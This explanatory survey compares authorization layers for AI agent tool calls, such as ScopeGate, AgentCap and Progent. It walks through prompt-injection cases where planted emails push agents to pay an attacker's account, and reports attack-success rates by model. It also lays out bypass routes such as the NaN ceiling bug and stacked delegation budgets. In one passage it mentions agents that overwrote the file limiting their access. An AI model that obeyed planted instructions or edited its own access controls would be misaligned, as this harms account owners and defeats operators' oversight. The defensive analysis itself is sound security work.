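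| Toolkit | What it limits or checks by default | What it passes on from the model |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists and, usually, the arguments have the right types | Any value of the right type |
| LlamaIndex, a framework for agents that work with documents | The tool exists | The arguments as the model wrote them |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe | The action is on a list, and the API key permits it | Amount, currency, customer, redirect address and other values |

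LangChain finds the function named in the model's call and runs it with the model's arguments. `acct_ATTACKER_999` is valid text, so it passes a type check just as the owner's real account ID would.

Developers can add the missing check themselves. LangChain has an optional step in which a person approves a call. LangChain's *Custom middleware* also describes hooks that run around each tool call, and these hooks can skip the call. The audit is about what happens when a developer adds neither.

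In *Restricted API keys*, Stripe recommends giving an agent a key with only the permissions it needs, and Stripe makes tools available according to those permissions. An agent can't issue refunds if its key lacks refund permission. If the key permits refunds, the toolkit doesn't check the amount or the recipient. Stripe's servers may apply further checks, which the audit didn't cover. Mellafe Zuvic presents the findings as gaps for developers to close and doesn't report a security flaw in any of the three.

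Two months later, Dantuluri and Sundi reached the same conclusion about LangGraph and extended it to AutoGen and CrewAI, another agent framework. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model and inspected the code of the other two. In all three, calls outside the agent's task would run by default. They acknowledge that none of these frameworks is presented as an authorization system.

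They rated the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, slightly higher. Its authorization rules tie each token to one server, so a token for the shop's calendar wouldn't work on its payment server. But they don't narrow an agent's permissions when it delegates work to another agent.

The missing check matters only if models propose harmful calls. Mellafe Zuvic summarizes a companion benchmark of 27 models in which planted text presented the attacker's action as part of the user's task. On average, 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials and 15 flagship models in 18.9%. GPT-4o-mini attempted it every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. In a separate set of runs, replacing a crude instruction with one that fitted the task raised Mistral Large's rate from 2.7% to 45.9%. The test environment blocked the actions, so all these rates measure attempts.

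### ScopeGate's checks in order

ScopeGate is a program that runs between the model and the tools. It compares each proposed call with a policy and returns "allow" or "deny" without using a model. In simplified form, a policy for the shop owner's agent could look like this:

```python
policy = {
    "update_payout_account": {
        "allowed_args": {"account": {"acct_MERCHANT_001"}},
        "needs_idempotency_key": True,
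    },
    "issue_refund": {
        "amount_field": "amount", "ceiling": 200,
        "needs_idempotency_key": True,
    },
}
```

After reading the attacker's email, the model proposes `update_payout_account` with `account` set to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. ScopeGate has five stages:

1. **Scope.** ScopeGate looks for the tool in the policy. `update_payout_account` is there, so the call continues. A tool that the operator hasn't listed would stop here.
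2. **Authorization.** The policy lists the permitted values for `account`, and `acct_ATTACKER_999` isn't one of them. ScopeGate denies the call, and the tool never runs.
3. **Money ceiling.** If the call had passed and involved a payment, the amount would have to be an ordinary number between zero and the ceiling.
4. **Idempotency.** A tool that changes something may need an idempotency key, an ID that lets a payment service recognize a repeated request. ScopeGate denies the call if the host application hasn't supplied one.
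5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows only calls that pass every check. If the checking code itself fails with an error, it also denies the call.

Mellafe Zuvic ran this example with real LangChain code and a simulated payment service. LangChain's default path changed the payout account to the attacker's. With ScopeGate in front of the tool, the authorization check blocked the same call.

The result depends on what the policy lists. The sample entry for `issue_refund` limits the amount but not the recipient, so a $150 refund to the attacker would pass. The published procedure applies the limit to each call separately and keeps no running total, so ten $150 refunds would also pass if each had its own idempotency key. ScopeGate checks only that a key is present, so the payment service must reject repeated keys. The model doesn't write this key, unlike the payment IDs in Zheng and colleagues'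 tests.

The published procedure doesn't read the user's ID either, so a shop with many users would need to load each user's policy, for example by filling the list of accounts from its database after login. If the host application mistook Alice for Bob, ScopeGate would enforce Bob's policy on Alice's calls.

### Where the policy may come from

Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly. This applies when the policy is written, when it is filled in at the start of a session and when it is refreshed later.

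An attacker can corrupt the policy before a session starts. Suppose the host application has a model extract the owner's payout account from her recent emails, then saves the answer as the permitted value. If one of those emails is from the attacker, the policy may list `acct_ATTACKER_999`. ScopeGate would then allow the attacker's account and refuse the owner's. Freezing or signing the policy wouldn't reveal the problem, because the policy wouldn't have changed during the run.

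The values also have to stay fixed for the whole conversation, unlike the query policy in ADK's session state, which tools could overwrite. Taken literally, the rule against model output excludes a policy that a developer drafted with a coding assistant. The rule would be hard to follow at companies where models write much of the code. Having a person check every account and limit against the company's records would remove most of the danger, but Mellafe Zuvic makes no exception for this.

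Under this condition, the agent can't switch the shop owner's payouts to a new bank account until someone adds the account to the policy. A settings page outside the agent, with its own login check, would be a sensible place to do that. Fixed values also delay the removal of permissions. If she closed `acct_MERCHANT_001` during a conversation, ScopeGate would keep accepting it until the next conversation, so the payment service would need to check the account's current status itself.

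### ScopeGate's test results

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 prepared ways of getting a forbidden call past ScopeGate, and none worked. The attempts included invisible characters, look-alike letters, misspelled tool names and values of the wrong type.

An early version failed one of these tests. It rejected any amount greater than the ceiling, but the special value NaN ("not a number") isn't greater than any number, so it passed. The current version accepts only finite numbers within the range.

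In another test, the model GLM-5.2 attacked ScopeGate for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its forbidden attempts. Nine other calls were malformed, and two legitimate calls went through. In a simulated payment service, GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.5-Air and Latam-GPT each proposed the attacker's payout in all 10 trials, and ScopeGate refused every one.

ScopeGate also allowed all 10 legitimate calls, but that is too few to show that it rarely refuses legitimate ones. A gate that wrongly refused 20% of legitimate calls would still allow all 10 about 10% of the time. In a real company, the refusal rate would depend mostly on how well the company's policy covered the work.

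The attack tests are small too, and ScopeGate's designer wrote them. They are mainly meant to find bugs such as the one with NaN. ScopeGate rejects any value outside the permitted list by design, so more ordinary attempts would add little. Mellafe Zuvic leaves longer attacks, outside testers and attempts to corrupt the policy for future work.

### AgentCap's signed tokens

ScopeGate returns an answer for each call. AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a signed token for each permitted action. The token is closer to Hardy's capability than ScopeGate's answer is.

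When the model proposes a call, a wrapper around the agent's tools sends the request to a policy engine. If the request meets the policy, the engine signs a token. A separate gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool. The sample policy for a bank transfer produces a token with these main contents:

| Content | Value for a bank transfer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and session | The agent and session that made the request | Another agent can't use the token without a valid delegation |
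| Action and resource | Write to `bank_account/transfers` | The token doesn't work for anything else |
| Declared intent | `pay_bill` or `send_payment` | A token for one purpose doesn't serve another |
| Lifetime | 30 seconds | An old token stops working |
| Budget | 1 call | The agent needs a new token for a second transfer |
| Prerequisite | `get_balance` | The agent must already hold a valid token for checking the balance |

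The token also records the agent's trust score, a reference to the log entry for the decision, and groups of permissions that the agent may not hold together. It doesn't identify the human user, so the host application has to connect each session to the right person, as it does with ScopeGate's policy.

The declared intent comes from the model, so it gives little protection against planted text. A model that has followed instructions in the attacker's email can still declare `send_payment`. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao therefore don't treat the declared intent as evidence of good intentions.

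The trust score starts at 0.8 by default. Each refused or abnormal call multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal call raises it by 1% of the gap between the score and 1. After three bad calls the score is 0.274, and AgentCap isolates the agent and revokes all its tokens.

The sample transfer policy also requires a score of at least 0.8. With the default settings, one refused call would lower the score to 0.56, and the agent would need 79 normal calls before it could make another transfer. An attacker who couldn't steal money could still use one planted instruction to stop the owner's agent from paying bills.

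### One delegation, with numbers

An agent that holds a token can give another agent some of its authority. Suppose that at 12:00:00 the shop's supervising agent has a refund token and wants a worker agent to handle two returns.

| | Supervisor's token | Worker's token | A request that AgentCap would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action and resource | Write to `orders/refunds` | The same | Write to `customers/accounts` |
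| Budget | 3 calls | 2 calls | 4 calls |
| Expiry | 12:01:00 | 12:00:30 | 12:02:00 |
| Further delegations allowed in the chain | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The action and resource must stay the same. The budget and expiry may stay the same or shrink, and the delegation depth must shrink. The worker could pass its authority to a third agent with a depth of 1, and that agent could pass it to a fourth with a depth of 0. The fourth agent couldn't delegate further. The policy must also allow the delegating agent's type to delegate to the receiving agent's type.

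When the worker issues a refund, the gateway follows the chain of tokens back to the one the policy engine signed, checking every signature and limit along the way. Revoking the supervisor's token also invalidates the worker's token. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

Because the resource can't change, the supervisor can't use this rule to limit the worker to Ana's refunds. It would have to start with a token for Ana's orders alone. Dantuluri and Sundi's own broker lets each delegation narrow the resource as well. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised agent could reach an average of 1.5 of 8,100 possible actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one credential. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, also lets each agent in a chain narrow the permissions,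 and adds a spending limit in dollars.

The token doesn't contain the call's argument values either. AgentCap checks those values when it issues a token, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't describe a second check when a worker uses delegated authority. Without one, the worker could use a valid transfer token with a different recipient. Shi and Mou had recommended naming the recipient in an approval token for this reason.

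### When several small budgets exceed the large one

Narrowing each token doesn't limit what a group of agents can do in total. AgentCap's rule compares each token only with its parent, so a supervisor with 3 calls could give two workers 2 calls each. Both tokens satisfy the rule, but together the workers have 4 calls. AgentCap's published description has no mention of a shared count.

In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) identify this weakness in signed delegation chains generally. In their design, delegating a call moves it out of the parent's budget. After giving 2 calls to the first worker, the supervisor has 1 left, so it can't give 2 to anyone else.

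Correct division isn't enough if a message gets lost. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a company authorizes two payments, and workers A and B get one each:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the reply never arrives.
3. The controlling program assumes that A failed and returns A's unit to the shared budget.
4. B receives that unit and makes another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

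The company has now made three payments with authority for two. To prevent this, Zhu and Wang keep A's unit reserved until the payment service confirms what happened. If confirmation never comes, the company loses the use of that unit, which is usually better than paying twice.

### Tracing where an argument came from

AgentCap defends against the attacker's email by checking the source of an argument. The developer marks some arguments as protected, such as the recipient of a transfer, and marks each source of information as trusted or untrusted. Normally, the user's request is trusted and free text from emails or documents isn't.

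During the run, AgentCap records which values appeared in which source. It blocks any call that uses a protected value found only in untrusted sources. Suppose the owner asks the agent to pay $80 to account 7734, and a planted note says to use account 9999 instead. AgentCap would block a transfer to 9999, which is found only in the note, but would allow one to 7734 because the owner's request includes it, even if that number also appears in an email.

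Unlike ScopeGate's fixed list, this lets the owner pay someone new without waiting for an operator to approve the account. But many ordinary requests don't contain the necessary value. If she writes "pay the attached invoice", the account number appears only in the invoice, so AgentCap would refuse the payment unless the developer had marked that field as trusted. If the field is trusted, anyone who can send her a convincing invoice can choose the recipient.

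A user can also mention an account without wanting to pay it. If she wrote "account 9999 looks suspicious, please check it", the number would come from a trusted source, and a planted instruction to pay 9999 would pass this check.

### AgentDojo and InjecAgent results

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on two collections of tasks with planted instructions. AgentDojo has 949 attacked cases in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054.

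| Test and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without | User's task completed under attack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

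Each condition ran once, so differences of about one percentage point, such as the one in task completion on AgentDojo, could easily be chance. The reductions in successful attacks are much too large to be chance. On InjecAgent, agents completed noticeably fewer tasks with AgentCap.

AgentCap also blocked some work when there was no attack. On AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, GPT-4o completed 76 with AgentCap and 79 without it, and GPT-5.4 completed 7 fewer with it. AgentCap rejects calls that, for example, lack a prerequisite or use a protected value it can't trace to a trusted source.

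Three kinds of attack still worked on GPT-4o. The first aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The second used an argument that the policy didn't protect, and the third used a protected value from a field that the policy hadn't labelled. The last two exploited mistakes in policies that AgentCap's own designers had written.

Those designers wrote each AgentDojo policy from the tool descriptions and the list of user tasks, then left it unchanged during the tests. A company wouldn't know in advance everything its customers might ask for, so its policy would probably block more legitimate work or leave more gaps.

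### Progent's model-written policies

Writing a policy for every tool takes time, so *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write the policy. The model reads the user's request and lists the calls the task should need, including permitted argument values. Ordinary code then checks each call against the list. The model can propose changes to the policy as the agent gathers more information.

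A solver, a program that checks whether logical statements can be true, compares each new policy with the old one. The new policy takes effect automatically unless it permits a call that the old one didn't, in which case it needs approval. A planted instruction might cause the model to add `send_email` to the policy, but the solver would detect the addition.

Progent breaks ScopeGate's rule about model output because a model writes its first policy. Mellafe Zuvic calls such designs circular, because the text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the permission for it. Shi and colleagues reply in part that the first policy comes only from the user's request, before the model has read anything untrusted. This is a reasonable answer for a personal assistant whose user is honest, as they assume, but it works badly for a shop, where Ana could ask for customer 5120's orders and the model might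 write a policy that allows it.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion of permissions automatically, to imitate a careless user. This removed the guarantee that permissions can't grow unnoticed, so the 1.0% depended partly on the model's judgment. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

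Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent themselves and report that more attacks succeeded against it than against AgentCap. Progent also completed fewer tasks. With GPT-4o, it completed 66 of the 97 ordinary tasks, ten fewer than AgentCap, and 59.64% of tasks under attack, compared with AgentCap's 74.88%. Its generated policies often allowed only values that the model had predicted, which blocked legitimate calls with other values. In their own tests, Shi and colleagues had found that Progent reduced task completion only slightly.

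The comparison is useful but uneven, because AgentCap used policies that its designers had written by hand for each area of the benchmark, while Progent had to produce its policies during the run. A team that can write good policies may prefer AgentCap. For an assistant with thousands of possible tasks, it would be fairer to compare Progent with a hurried or incomplete handwritten policy, but neither paper makes that comparison.

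### What each design has to trust

ScopeGate and AgentCap depend on every call going through the check. An agent with command-line access might reach the payment service another way, much as some agents in the hotel experiment overwrote the file that limited their access. Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate inside the agent's own application, but it could also run as a separate gateway, which would be safer if the agent can execute code.

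Beyond that, the designs rely on different things:

| | ScopeGate | AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the policy | The operator, without using model output | A developer, who also labels sources and protected arguments |
| What else must be reliable | The data behind the permitted values | The signing keys, the source labels and the reports of abnormal calls |
| An account number found only in an email | Refused, unless the policy lists it | Refused, if the recipient is protected and the email untrusted |
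| An account number that the user typed | Refused, unless the policy lists it | Passes the source check |
| An amount that is too high | Refused above the ceiling | No numeric limit in the policy language |
| Many small payments | No running total | Limited by each token's budget, but the agent can request new tokens |

The row about typed numbers matters most for user identity. AgentCap normally trusts the user's request because it is designed for attacks that arrive in emails and documents. If a tool took `user_id` from the model, Ana could type "show me customer 5120's orders", and the number would pass the source check. The shop should therefore still supply her ID as an injected argument. With ScopeGate, the policy for Ana's session could list only her own ID, 4817, and a call with 5120 would fail no matter who had written the number.

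### What a mistake in the policy lets through

Both designs always give the same answer to the same call under the same conditions. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based check for tool calls, warns that this consistency doesn't make the answer correct. A wrong rule or a missing exception produces the same wrong decision every time.

A mistake in a ScopeGate policy usually lets through a particular value or range. If the operator types a refund ceiling of 2,000 instead of 200, an attacker who plants an instruction can take ten times as much per refund. If someone adds the attacker's account to the permitted list, the agent can pay that account but still can't pay accounts that aren't on the list. Leaving an argument out of the policy is worse, because the model can then set it to any value.

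A wrong source label in AgentCap can expose more. Suppose a developer marks the shop's supplier directory as trusted, but suppliers can edit their own entries. A supplier could then enter any account number, and AgentCap would accept it as the recipient of a transfer. *Agenra* (2026), a policy language with mathematical proofs for its central checking code, has the same limit. A trusted search tool can still return text that an attacker wrote, and the proofs don't make up for a rule that the developer left out.

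AgentCap includes a program that looks for some mistakes before deployment. It compares the permissions in a policy and reports combinations that an agent could hold together, such as reading customer data and sending messages outside the company. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it also found that no agent could use `delete_customer`, because two rules contradicted each other. But it works from the policy's labels, so it would treat the supplier directory as trusted too. Someone at the shop would have to find that error by asking who can edit the directory.
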